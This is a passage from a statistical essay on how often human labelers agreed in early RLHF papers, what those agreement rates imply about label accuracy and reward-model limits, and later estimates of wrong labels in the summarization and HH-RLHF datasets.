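### Comparing the 63 percent with InstructGPT

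Anthropic's 63 percent is 9.6 points below the rate for InstructGPT's training labelers and 14.3 points below the rate for its held-out labelers. But a difference in who is being compared can produce a gap of that size by itself. On the summarization pairs from the small imitation model, the three kinds of agreement rate spanned 9 points.

The 63 percent also leaves a wide range open for the rate between two Anthropic workers, which the paper doesn't report. The geometric-mean limit applied earlier to the summarization labelers also sets a floor here. If two Anthropic researchers agreed 73 percent of the time, as OpenAI's did, two workers could have agreed as little as

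50 + 13² / 23 ≈ 57 percent

of the time. There is no upper limit short of 100, because workers who share a standard that the researchers reject can agree with each other perfectly. A rate of 72.6 percent, the same as InstructGPT's, is therefore entirely possible.

InstructGPT's unstated treatment of ties, which could shift its rate by 20 points or so, adds to the uncertainty.

### InstructGPT's own comparison

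Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" and compare them with the 73±4 percent for summarization researchers. This compares labelers with researchers, and the two papers probably report different kinds of margin. If InstructGPT's margins are 95 percent intervals, the rate for its training labelers is between about 71 and 74 percent. The ±4 is one standard error, so the 95 percent interval for the summarization researchers is about 65 to 81 percent. Almost any rate from the high 60s to the high 70s would have looked similar to the researchers' rate.

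InstructGPT's task was also much broader than summarization, but that doesn't necessarily make the comparisons harder. Two short summaries of the same post by the same model are often nearly the same, whereas one answer to an open request may follow the instruction while the other ignores it. High agreement on pairs where only one answer follows the instruction would be little evidence that labelers could tell two good answers apart.

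Agreement between two summarization labelers is the closer match. On the training data, it was almost the same as agreement between InstructGPT's training labelers. In the main summarization evaluation, two labelers agreed 73±2 percent of the time, against 77.3 percent for InstructGPT's held-out labelers, a gap of about 2 standard errors. So InstructGPT's labelers agreed about as often as the summarization labelers, or slightly more often, on a broader set of tasks.

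## How accurate could the labels be, given these rates?

If two equally good labelers agree on 73 percent of comparisons and make their mistakes independently, each picks the better output about 84 percent of the time. If some comparisons are harder than others, accuracy can be as low as 73 percent. If some comparisons mislead most labelers, it can be as low as 16 percent. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, and the papers contain only a little. None of the four papers infers accuracy from agreement between labelers in this way, so the estimates and predictions below are new calculations from their published rates.

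### Independent errors

Suppose that one of the two outputs in each comparison is better. One labeler picks it with probability p and another with probability q, and knowing that one of them was wrong tells you nothing about whether the other was. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Rearranged, this becomes

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is the chance-corrected agreement for two options. Each bracket on the right is one labeler's accuracy on the same scale, where 0 means guessing by coin toss and 1 means always being right. So the corrected agreement is the product of the two labelers' corrected accuracies.

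If two labelers are equally accurate and agree at rate a, each is right with probability p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For 73 percent agreement, the square root is about 0.68 and p is about 0.84. The labelers are right more often than they agree because they usually make mistakes on different comparisons. Out of 100 comparisons, both are right on about 70.5, both are wrong on about 2.5, and they disagree on the other 27.

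The equation has a second solution, in which both labelers are right only 16 percent of the time. Few people would do so much worse than chance, but a version of this solution comes up again below.

A single agreement rate also can't determine two different accuracies. Labelers who are 90 and 79 percent accurate agree 73 percent of the time, and so do labelers who are 100 and 73 percent accurate. This matters for Anthropic's 63 percent, which compares workers with researchers. The workers' accuracy depends on how good the researchers were:

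- 63 percent if the researchers were always right.
- 69 percent if the researchers were as accurate as the same formula makes OpenAI's summarization researchers, who agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.
- 75 percent if the researchers made as many mistakes as the workers.

### Harder and easier comparisons

The independent-error model assumes that every comparison is equally hard. This is clearly false in the summarization data, where one comparison split 22 labelers evenly and another got a unanimous vote.

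To allow for difficulty, give each comparison a number, its lean. Take the share of labelers who would pick the better output, double it and subtract 1. The lean is 1 if everyone would pick the better output, 0 if they would split evenly, and −1 if everyone would pick the worse one. For two labelers drawn at random from a large pool,

2a − 1 = the average of lean²

2 × accuracy − 1 = the average of lean

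Suppose that no comparison has a negative lean, meaning that labelers never do worse than chance on any of them. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so accuracy can't be lower than the agreement rate. The average of the squares is also at least as large as the square of the average, so accuracy can't be higher than the independent-error estimate. At 73 percent agreement, accuracy therefore lies between 73 and 84 percent. Three cases that all give 73 percent agreement show the range:

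- On every comparison, 84 percent of labelers pick the better output. Accuracy is 84 percent.
- On half the comparisons 95 percent pick the better output, and on the other half 67 percent do. Accuracy is 81 percent.
- On 46 of every 100 comparisons everyone picks the better output, and on the other 54 people choose at random. They agree on 46 + 27 = 73 and are right on 46 + 27 = 73.

In the last case, people may split evenly on the 54 comparisons because the two outputs are equally good. Neither choice would then be wrong, so an agreement rate of 73 percent is compatible with perfect labels if enough of the comparisons are ties.

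*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves similar limits for any number of options. If one labeler being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, average accuracy is at most the square root of the agreement rate, or about 85 percent here. With only two options, the limit is 84 percent. The paper also shows that a labeler's accuracy is at least the agreement rate if, on the items another labeler gets wrong, the first is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. For comparisons, accuracy falls below the agreement rate exactly when labelers tend to get the same ones wrong.

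### Comparisons that mislead

Some outputs look better than they are. A summary may be fluent but reverse who did what, or a chat reply may cite a web page that doesn't exist. If most labelers pick the worse output, the lean is negative, but its square is still positive, so it raises the agreement rate just as a lean toward the better output would.

Suppose that on four out of five comparisons, 84 percent of labelers pick the better output, and on the fifth, 84 percent pick the worse one. Two labelers still agree 73 percent of the time, but accuracy is

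0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 ≈ 70 percent

If half the comparisons are misleading, accuracy is 50 percent. If all of them are, it is 16 percent, the second solution from earlier. The 2019 votes between copied and human-written summaries are close to the case where all comparisons are misleading, if the researchers judged those summaries correctly. The labelers probably agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time and picked the summary the researchers thought worse nearly 90 percent of the time.

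The table applies these limits to the published rates of agreement between two labelers. The InstructGPT rows assume that agreement was counted over pairs of answers.

| Labels | Agreement | Accuracy if no comparison misleads | Accuracy if any can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 summaries, all training data | 72% | 72–83% | 17–83% |
| 2020 summaries, pairs from the large RLHF model | 60% | 60–72% | 28–72% |
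| 2020 summaries of news articles | 67% | 67–79% | 21–79% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 73–84% | 16–84% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 77–87% | 13–87% |
| 2019 sentiment, best of four | 38% | 38–56% | 0–56% |
| 2019 TL;DR, best of four | 46% | 46–65% | 0–65% |

For the best-of-four tasks, "no comparison misleads" means that the best output is always the most popular choice. The lower limit is 0 because labelers can agree 38 or 46 percent of the time without ever choosing the best output.

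In most rows, sampling error matters much less than the assumptions. A margin of 1.5 points on a 73 percent agreement rate moves the 84 percent accuracy estimate by about 1 point. The only exception is the row for pairs from the RLHF model, where the agreement rate has a margin of 6 points.

### Testing the model on majority votes

One result from the 2020 paper helps choose a figure within the 72 to 83 percent range. Taking the majority choice of three labelers, as Stiennon and colleagues did on part of the training data, raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

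Labelers also agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, so the independent-error model makes labelers and researchers equally accurate, at about 83 percent. A majority of three labelers is then right with probability

3 × 0.83² − 2 × 0.83³ ≈ 0.92

and agrees with a researcher with probability

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

The prediction is 78 percent and the reported figure is 77.

At the other end of the range, all labelers pick the better output on 44 percent of comparisons and guess at random on the rest. A majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one, so voting would leave agreement with researchers at 72 percent. The 5-point gain from voting therefore suggests that many of the labelers' mistakes were individual slips that a vote can correct. If researchers lean the same way as labelers on each comparison, and nothing misleads either group, the figures of 72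 and 77 percent together put label accuracy between about 80 and 82 percent. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in those figures, and the paper gives no margins of error for either. If the majority's true rate of agreement with researchers were 75 percent, label accuracy could be as low as 76 percent.

The model does worse on the headline pairs, which come from the small imitation model, predicting that a researcher agrees with a single labeler 71 percent of the time and with the majority of three labelers 77 percent of the time. The paper reports 77 percent for a single labeler and 84 percent for a majority of three or more. Both gaps could arise because the researchers labeled easier pairs than the ones used to calculate the labelers' own agreement rate.

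### Testing it on the 2019 labels

With four options, the formula keeps the same shape if labelers who miss the best output spread their picks evenly over the other three:

(4a − 1)/3 = (4p − 1)/3 × (4q − 1)/3

This lets us predict how often an author and a labeler should agree, using the agreement rates among authors and among labelers. Ziegler and colleagues report all three rates in their appendix table.

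| | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' accuracy, inferred from agreement with each other | 56% | 65% |
| Authors' accuracy, inferred from agreement with each other | 78% | 77% |
| Predicted author-labeler agreement | 47% | 52% |
| Reported author-labeler agreement | 44±5% | 38±5% |
| Labelers' accuracy, inferred from agreement with authors | 52% | 44% |

The prediction is well within the margin of error on sentiment, but 14 points too high on TL;DR. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three rates, the TL;DR gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in a hundred tries. As the last row shows, the labelers' agreement with each other alone implies 65 percent accuracy on TL;DR, but their accuracy was about 44 percent by the standard the authors shared.

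The labelers seem to have had something in common that the authors did not. They may have cared more about grammar, say, or less about whether the summary missed the point. The shared trait need not be the habit of picking copied text, since the starting model wrote these summaries and seldom copied whole sentences. The two groups may also have found different comparisons easy. The formula gives the highest author-labeler rate that the other two rates allow, so the actual rate will be lower if labelers are consistent on one set of posts and authors on another.

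These estimates assume the table is right, but the paper's main text contradicts it. If the main text is right and two rows of the table were swapped, the large gap between the predicted and reported author-labeler rates moves from TL;DR to sentiment. The predicted rate would be 52 percent on sentiment, against a reported 38, and 47 percent on TL;DR, against a reported 46. That would suggest the labelers agreed with the authors about what makes a good summary but not about what makes a sentence cheerful. This is hard to reconcile with the results on the two tasks, which is a little more reason to trust the table.

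### Estimating each labeler separately

Inferring accuracy from agreement is much older than RLHF. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true answer. In their model, each item has a true category, each category has a frequency, and each observer has a probability of giving each answer for each true category. The key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) puts it, is that observers' answers are independent once the true category is known. The independent-error model is the simplest case of this model, with two equally common categories and one accuracy per person.

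They fit the model with the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each observer against it. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is true, giving more weight to the observers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting labelers' votes by accuracy can overturn a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, where the first covers 20 percent of items. Two annotators choose the first category, and the most accurate of the three chooses the second. The probability that the majority is right is 11 percent, partly because the first category is rare and partly because the two who chose it often do so by mistake. When labelers compare model outputs shown in random order, neither side is rare, so only accuracy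 matters. One labeler who is right 90 percent of the time exactly balances two who are right 75 percent of the time.

Telling good labelers from bad ones in this way takes at least three people. Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of comparisons, A and C on 70 percent, and B and C on 65 percent. The corrected scores are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Each is the product of two people's corrected accuracies, so A's is

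√(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8

which makes A 90 percent accurate. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 75 percent for C. Stiennon and colleagues had the data for this, because they gave every labeler some questions from a shared pool. They used the agreement rates from that pool directly and called them "crude measures of quality".

Later work has made the model more realistic and clarified when it can be trusted. Dawid and Skene did not prove that the data determine the right answer, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), but others later proved this for special cases, including the case where each person has a single accuracy. Some of these methods need good statistics on how triples of people answer, and they work poorly when labels are scarce, as they are in RLHF data, where most comparisons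 have only one label.

Another extension, called GLAD, adds difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to measurement with language models, recommends the Dawid-Skene model for combining several annotators whose biases may differ, and describes GLAD as the version for items of unequal difficulty. Each labeler has an ability α, each item has an easiness β, and the probability of a correct label is

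1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A labeler with an ability of 1.5 is right 82 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 50 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 0. On a misleading comparison, with an easiness of −1, the same labeler is right 18 percent of the time. The votes on a misleading comparison look exactly like the votes on an item with an easiness of 1 where the other output is better. Anyone fitting the model has to decide in advance which of the two it is, usually by assuming that able labelers are more often right than wrong.

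### Errors that labelers and researchers share

Any calculation that uses only people's choices has the same problem as GLAD. Suppose we keep every vote on a comparison but swap which output is really better. Every agreement rate stays the same, whether between labelers, between researchers or between the two groups, and so does the result of every majority vote. The calculation therefore can't tell the original case from the swapped one.

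The 2019 check could only detect errors that labelers and authors didn't share. If both groups had preferred the same wrong summaries, the table would have shown good agreement, and more labelers, more researchers or a better model would not have revealed the error. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point about Dawid and Skene's model, which can't separate truth from error if too many annotators consistently give the wrong answer. They also describe a milder case from one author's work on marking names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed on more errors than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

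Detecting errors that labelers share requires a standard that doesn't come from their own choices, such as a fact or a pair of outputs where someone deliberately made one better. The 2020 paper has one test that uses such pairs. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group preferred the edited version to the original 84.1 percent of the time. If every edit was an improvement, that figure directly measures label accuracy, and it is close to what the independent-error model gives for the training data. The match is weak evidence, because pairs of summaries that differ in one detail are unusual and the editors came from the same pool of labelers, with the same instructions.

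When the improvement made the summary shorter, the second group preferred it only 76.4 percent of the time. The labelers may share a preference for longer summaries, which would raise the ordinary agreement rates without making the labels more accurate. The editors may also have cut something that other people wanted to keep.

### Does 73 percent agreement limit the reward model?

A model trained on human labels can agree with people more than they agree with each other, though people often assume it can't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the mistaken claim in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides, even though an earlier review had listed 20 systems that exceeded the supposed limit.

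A reward model can agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other. If each labeler is right 84 percent of the time and their errors are independent, two labelers agree 73 percent of the time, while a reward model that always picks the better output agrees with a single labeler 84 percent of the time.

The best possible prediction of a single label is whatever most labelers would choose. How often this prediction succeeds depends on how lopsided the votes are, not on whether the majority is right. At 73 percent agreement, the limit on a reward model's measured accuracy is therefore between 73 and 84 percent. The limit is 73 percent only when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split.

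Richie and colleagues tested the claim with two simulated annotators who labeled items as positive or negative with a good deal of randomness. They trained a simple model on 500 labels from each annotator, then compared all three on 100 new items. Averaged over 100 runs, chance-corrected agreement was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The formula's upper limit for the model is √0.16 = 0.4.

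The model still agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other when they had different thresholds for calling an item positive, because it learned a threshold in between. It agreed with them less than they agreed with each other in some runs where they relied on information that it didn't have, particularly when its own choices were random too. A reward model could be in that position if labelers looked things up and it couldn't, or if it was too small to follow a long post.

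Reward models of the period did not reach the limit. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time. Under the independent-error model, the reward model was about as accurate as one labeler, and both picked the better summary nearly 80 percent of the time. An ideal model would have agreed with the labelers 79 percent of the time, about 12 points more often than the reward model did. Similarly, InstructGPT's reward models predicted their training labelers' choices 72.4 percent of the time, and those labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time.

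The limit also works in reverse. Anthropic doesn't report how often two of its workers agreed, but its largest reward model predicted their choices about 72 percent of the time. No model could do that if two workers agreed less than

(1 + 0.44²) / 2 ≈ 60 percent

of the time. This assumes that the reward model couldn't recognize individual workers and learn their separate tastes. It might have done so to some extent, because about 20 people wrote most of the conversations.

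Showing that a reward model is more accurate than its labelers requires a stricter test. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model with the majority vote of several people. Under their two assumptions about errors, the model is more accurate than the average person if its rate of agreement with that vote is higher than the upper limit on the average person's accuracy. With labelers who agree 73 percent of the time, a reward model would have to match the majority on more than about 84 percent of comparisons. None of the four papers reports a test like this on its own training labels.

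A reward model that passed could still be wrong wherever most labelers are wrong. In the earlier example, where one comparison in five misleads 84 percent of labelers, a single labeler is right 70 percent of the time. A reward model that had learned the majority's choice perfectly would agree with single labelers 84 percent of the time and be right 80 percent of the time. More labels from the same people would not raise its accuracy. Length may be a real case of a model learning a bias and strengthening it. When an edit that improved a summary also shortened it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6 percent of the time, about 14 percentage points less often than people did.

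## Did the papers treat agreement as proof of correct labels?

None of the four papers claims that agreement proves the labels correct, though the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues comes close. It lists agreement as one of its checks that labelers' preferences "reflect a real quality difference", and it calls a labeler's rate of agreement with the researchers "labeler accuracy". The other three are more cautious. Some later papers are less cautious, and at least one misreports who agreed with whom.

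| Paper | How the authors describe the labels or the agreement | What they say a label should match |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | "A significant amount of signal", but worse than their own labels | No "unambiguous ground truth" |
| Stiennon and colleagues | "High labeler-researcher agreement" | A good summary "according to our judgments" |
| Ouyang and colleagues | "Quite high" | What the user wanted, as far as the labeler can tell |
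| Bai and colleagues | Poor | "Helpful" and "harmless" as the workers "see fit" |

### Accuracy by the researchers' standard

Calling the agreement rate "accuracy" makes sense because Stiennon and colleagues define a label as correct when the labeler picks the summary a researcher would have picked.

The researchers also applied this definition when choosing among reward models. They tested the candidates only on choices that labelers had made with enough confidence for the researchers to expect an 80 percent match with their own. Agreement with the researchers therefore helped decide which reward model trained the final policy.

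"Our judgments" were not unanimous, since two researchers picked different summaries in about a quarter of the headline comparisons. In those cases, the researchers have no shared choice unless they vote. Their appendix blames much of the noise on comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective", while their discussion calls deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward". Both can be true, since people can easily list the qualities of a good summary and still disagree about how to weigh them. But the case for using researchers' labels as the standard relies on the task being straightforward, and the difficulty of the comparisons weakens it.

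Agreement with the researchers is weak evidence of quality by other standards, including one the paper suggests. The researchers judge a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. They could test that without asking for anyone's preference, by showing people only the summary and asking them questions about the post. In the beach example, someone who read only the poster's own summary might wrongly answer that the poster had been on dates before. The labelers' "naive interpretations" of each summary came close to this test, but labelers and researchers had both read the post before they chose between summaries, so they knew what each summary was meant to say.

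The remark about a "real quality difference" comes in a passage on news articles, which the models had not trained on. Yet the paper's rates of agreement between labelers and researchers all come from Reddit posts. For news, the researchers report only how often two labelers agreed, plus their own reading of 143 comparisons.

The same passage mentions a second check, that the models weren't merely exploiting length or copying. This check can detect a habit that labelers and researchers share, and it found a preference for longer summaries. After adjusting for length, the large RLHF model still beat the human-written summaries about 65 percent of the time, down roughly 5 points. The agreement rates didn't reveal this preference because the researchers shared it. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer summary can include more of the post.

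Stiennon and colleagues limited their own claim by warning against a researcher "gold standard" for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, and they called for the affected groups to take part. InstructGPT involved such a task because customers could ask for almost anything and sometimes raised controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues partly followed this advice by looking for labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. But their screening test still scored candidates against the researchers' own labels. Those labels were the obvious answer key, though a more varied panel could have written it.

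Ziegler and colleagues also mention "gold-standard labels from the authors", which Scale sometimes used to check its freelancers. They can use that term and still deny that there is an unambiguous ground truth if "gold standard" only means what the authors would have chosen. The table of agreement rates, their evidence that their own labels were better, shows only that the authors were more consistent, since they agreed with each other far more often than labelers did. Two people who worked on the same project would probably agree more than two strangers, whether or not their idea of a good summary was sound. The labelers' votes for copied text are better evidence that something was wrong.

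They also ran one experiment in which every label was correct by construction. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to score how positive a text is, then used it in place of the labeler, always picking the continuation with the higher score. People preferred a policy trained on human choices to the resulting policy in 77 percent of cases. They came from the same pool as the people who had made those choices, which favours that result. Still, it suggests that perfectly correct labels are of limited use if they measure something slightly different from what people want.

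### Consistency without a claim to correctness

Ouyang and colleagues write that their labelers' agreement rates are "quite high" despite the complexity of the task, but they don't say that the labels were correct.

The papers' separate measures of truthfulness also relied on people's judgment. Labelers marked made-up information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers on tasks with a source text, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's, and people rated the answers to TruthfulQA. Asking about truth directly is better than inferring it from preferences, but neither measure would detect a false claim that labelers failed to notice. That risk is probably smaller when they have the source text.

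Bai and colleagues took a different position at the outset, writing that their goal was to test training techniques, not to "define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. On that view, a worker who disagrees with a researcher hasn't made a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with calling 63 percent agreement poor. They may have hoped that workers would come to share the researchers' view without much instruction.

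"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes training on the data despite low labeler agreement and looking for other evidence that the data was good enough. The researchers tried to use the HHH evaluation as an independent standard. They also split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. This test can detect a policy that exploits the quirks of one reward model. But both halves came from the same workers, so a preference that the workers shared would raise both scores.

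Workers preferred the trained model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, but the researchers also caution that this may not represent performance on real tasks. For honesty, they hope for methods that don't depend on labelers, because "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment".

### How later papers read the figures

The clearest misquotation concerns Anthropic's 63 percent. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write that Anthropic observed this rate of agreement "among their annotators", but the figure is for agreement between workers and researchers. They also write that OpenAI selected annotators with a high rate of agreement "with each other (76%)". OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, and the 76 percent matches neither of the InstructGPT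 rates.

Mistaking agreement between workers and researchers for agreement among workers affects Lodoen and Orchard's argument. They worry that annotators' unseen values become the "correct" way to write. If Anthropic's workers had rarely agreed with each other, their individual tastes would have partly cancelled out in the reward model. With low agreement between workers and researchers, the workers could still have shared a taste that the company's staff did not, which is closer to what Lodoen and Orchard fear.

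Gooding and Mansoor correctly describe the 63 percent as agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. They add that agreement "between authors and raters" turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Readers will probably take "authors" to mean the paper's authors, but it presumably means crowdworkers, because in Anthropic's experiment workers reviewed conversations that other workers had written.

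They think agreement mostly reflects how far apart two summaries are in quality. They illustrate this with imitations of the Mona Lisa. People will agree about which copy is better if one is plainly worse, and disagree if the two are about equally good. A high agreement rate then reflects the pairs as much as the people, and a company that tries to maximize agreement will collect comparisons that teach a model only obvious things. This fits the OpenAI data, where agreement fell as the policies improved. But it assumes that the difference people see is a real difference in quality. If one summary merely looks better, people will agree just as often.

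The researchers compared their reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries to test what the models had learned. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Training comparisons | Correlation with factual consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| A spread of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.74 |
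| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |

So training on the comparisons that labelers agreed on did teach models something that experts also recognize. But the pattern doesn't entirely support Gooding and Mansoor's account. They give factual correctness as an example of what is hard to label and most worth paying people for, yet the model trained on the easiest comparisons tracked it best. Each model learned from only 2,000 comparisons, so some of these differences may not hold up with more data.

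Other work uses agreement between people as the standard for a model. Stiennon and colleagues did this from the start, writing that their larger reward model "begins approaching the accuracy of a single human". Accuracy here means predicting labelers' choices, but elsewhere in the paper a labeler's accuracy means agreeing with the researchers. A reader who misses the change could conclude that the model judged summaries nearly as well as a person.

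The same kind of comparison now appears in tests of AI judges. *HumanAgencyBench* states that crowdworkers "are not a source of ground truth", but it also counts in favour of its AI judge, o3, that o3 agreed with the workers' average rating better than individual workers did. These views are compatible because a judge that closely follows a noisy group's average is at least picking up something the group has in common, though the group may still be wrong.

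They make a bolder inference from agreement between AI judges. Four models scored replies from 20 AI assistants, and agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. The more recent models agreed more, which the researchers call "encouraging evidence for the quality of LLM evaluation". The agreement is some evidence of quality, since judges that scored at random would not agree. But companies train these models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the judges are likely to share mistakes, perhaps more than a few dozen labelers would. Agreement also varied with the question, and two of the judges reached 0.93 on whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user but 0.63 on whether it encourages learning.

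### The 2023 critique

Hagendorff and Fabi don't accept researchers' judgments as a baseline until the researchers agree well enough among themselves. They propose doing things in this order:

1. A group of experts settles on criteria for a good summary and trains until its members agree above some threshold.
2. A small group of labelers then rates some of the same summaries, and the researchers measure how closely the ratings match the experts'.
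3. If the match is poor, the labelers get help, such as a model that explains technical terms or one that points out flaws in a summary.
4. Only after that do the researchers hire the remaining labelers.

They also suggest replacing comparisons with ratings on a six-point scale and measuring agreement by the average squared difference. Ratings of 4 and 5 would have a squared difference of 1, and ratings of 2 and 6 would have one of 16. This fixes one weakness of the agreement percentages in the early papers, which don't show how far apart two people's ratings are.

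Hagendorff and Fabi don't specify a threshold for their proposal. They cite the 60 percent agreement among Ziegler's authors and the 73 percent among Stiennon's as evidence that researchers don't necessarily agree, but they don't adjust for the number of options. Corrected for chance, the two figures are almost identical, at 0.47 and 0.46, so a threshold stated as a raw percentage would treat equally consistent researchers differently.

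Their first step is also in tension with their warning about the 95 percent agreement after discussion. Experts who refine their criteria until they agree are under the same pressure to conform, and could pass the threshold by learning each other's habits. Having the experts rate new summaries separately would reduce that pressure, but any habits they had already picked up would remain.

Their other suggestions are more useful for judging correctness because they don't rely on agreement. They recommend checking whether ratings rise with word count, measuring how much of a summary is copied from the source, and recording how long each labeler takes. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers checked for copying because it was quick, which could have been tested with response times.

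Hagendorff and Fabi also reject the idea that summarization is simple enough for the researchers' view to serve as the standard. They note that most of the 2020 labelers were in their twenties, so the summaries probably leave out things that matter to older readers. They have no data for this, and agreement rates couldn't settle it, because people of similar age may well leave out the same things. Asking older readers to compare the same summaries would test it directly.

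## What did later checks of these labels find?

Later studies estimated that 15 to 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data were wrong, depending on what they checked the labels against. They also found that Anthropic's workers slightly preferred replies that agreed with the user. Nearly all of this work uses two public datasets: the summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 comparisons. OpenAI didn't release InstructGPT's comparisons with the paper.

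A label can look wrong to a checker because the labeler made a careless mistake, had different preferences from the checker, or made an error that many labelers share. Careless mistakes and different preferences both lower the agreement rate, so a low rate is not enough to distinguish them, while shared errors raise it.

### Agreement as a filter

Gooding and Mansoor found that, on the summarization data, a reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels beat one trained on the highest-agreement comparisons. If agreement measured quality, keeping only the comparisons labelers agree on should have produced the better model. They also trained a model on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons as an unfiltered baseline.

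The 1,267 test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, so the expert ratings of news summaries are a better standard. Experts rated the summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaged over these four qualities, the rank correlation between the reward model's scores and the expert ratings was 0.13 when the model was trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement, 0.57 with the highest agreement, 0.57 with a spread of agreement levels, and 0.63 with a random sample. Selecting for high agreement was therefore no better than choosing comparisons at random, although a model trained only on the most disputed comparisons learned very little.

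The separate correlations are less reliable than they look. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set and the spread set had similar mixes of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Such a large difference between similar sets means the result depends heavily on which 2,000 comparisons each contained.

They also trained a small summarizer against each reward model and measured how much its wording overlapped with human-written summaries. The spread set again did best, and the highest-agreement set produced no gain on two of the three measures. Overlap is a crude measure, but these results agree with the others.

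Agreement can therefore identify comparisons whose labels contain little information, but it doesn't show why. The lowest-agreement set probably includes both careless labels and pairs like the two road-trip summaries, where either choice is reasonable. The filter would miss errors that most labelers share.

### How many of Anthropic's labels are wrong?

The estimates for HH-RLHF come from very different methods. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the labels and counted the pairs where their average score favoured the reply the worker had rejected. *RLTHF* (2025) did much the same with a single reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three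 people checked whether the preferred replies answered the question correctly. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro which labels were clearly wrong.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | Training set | About 25% |
| *RLTHF* | One reward model trained on the same labels | Full set | 25% |
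| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Cleanlab | 321,600 entries, apparently each training pair twice | 39% |
| *Wait, that's not an option* | Three people checking facts | 50 preferred replies | Over 40% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,490 random training pairs | 15% |

The 25 percent figures mostly measure how well a reward model fits its data. A model that predicts 75 percent of workers' choices fails to predict the other 25 percent, whether the worker made a mistake, had unusual preferences or was right where the model was wrong.

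To check the workers' labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs too. On the 500 pairs where the ten models most strongly favored the worker's choice, GPT-4 agreed with the worker 96 percent of the time. On the 500 where they most strongly favored the other reply, GPT-4 agreed with the worker 16 percent of the time. Where the models had almost no preference, GPT-4 agreed 54 percent of the time, close to chance. In one such pair, either choice would be reasonable. A user wants help setting up a running routine, and one reply asks what kind of running they are interested in, while the other asks what kind of program they are looking for.

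The researchers also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The two tenths whose labels least matched the ten models' predictions produced reward models that did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels made those tenths useful for training. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could selection alone. Suppose workers choose at random whenever a long and a short reply are equally good, and the rest of the data favours long replies. The ten models' predictions will then conflict with the labels that favour short replies, and a model trained only on those labels will learn to prefer short replies everywhere.

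*RLTHF* reports a more practical test. Its researchers reversed the distrusted labels, 25 percent of those in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the summarization data, and language models trained on the result performed better overall. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But reversing labels also erases minority preferences and leaves shared errors in place.

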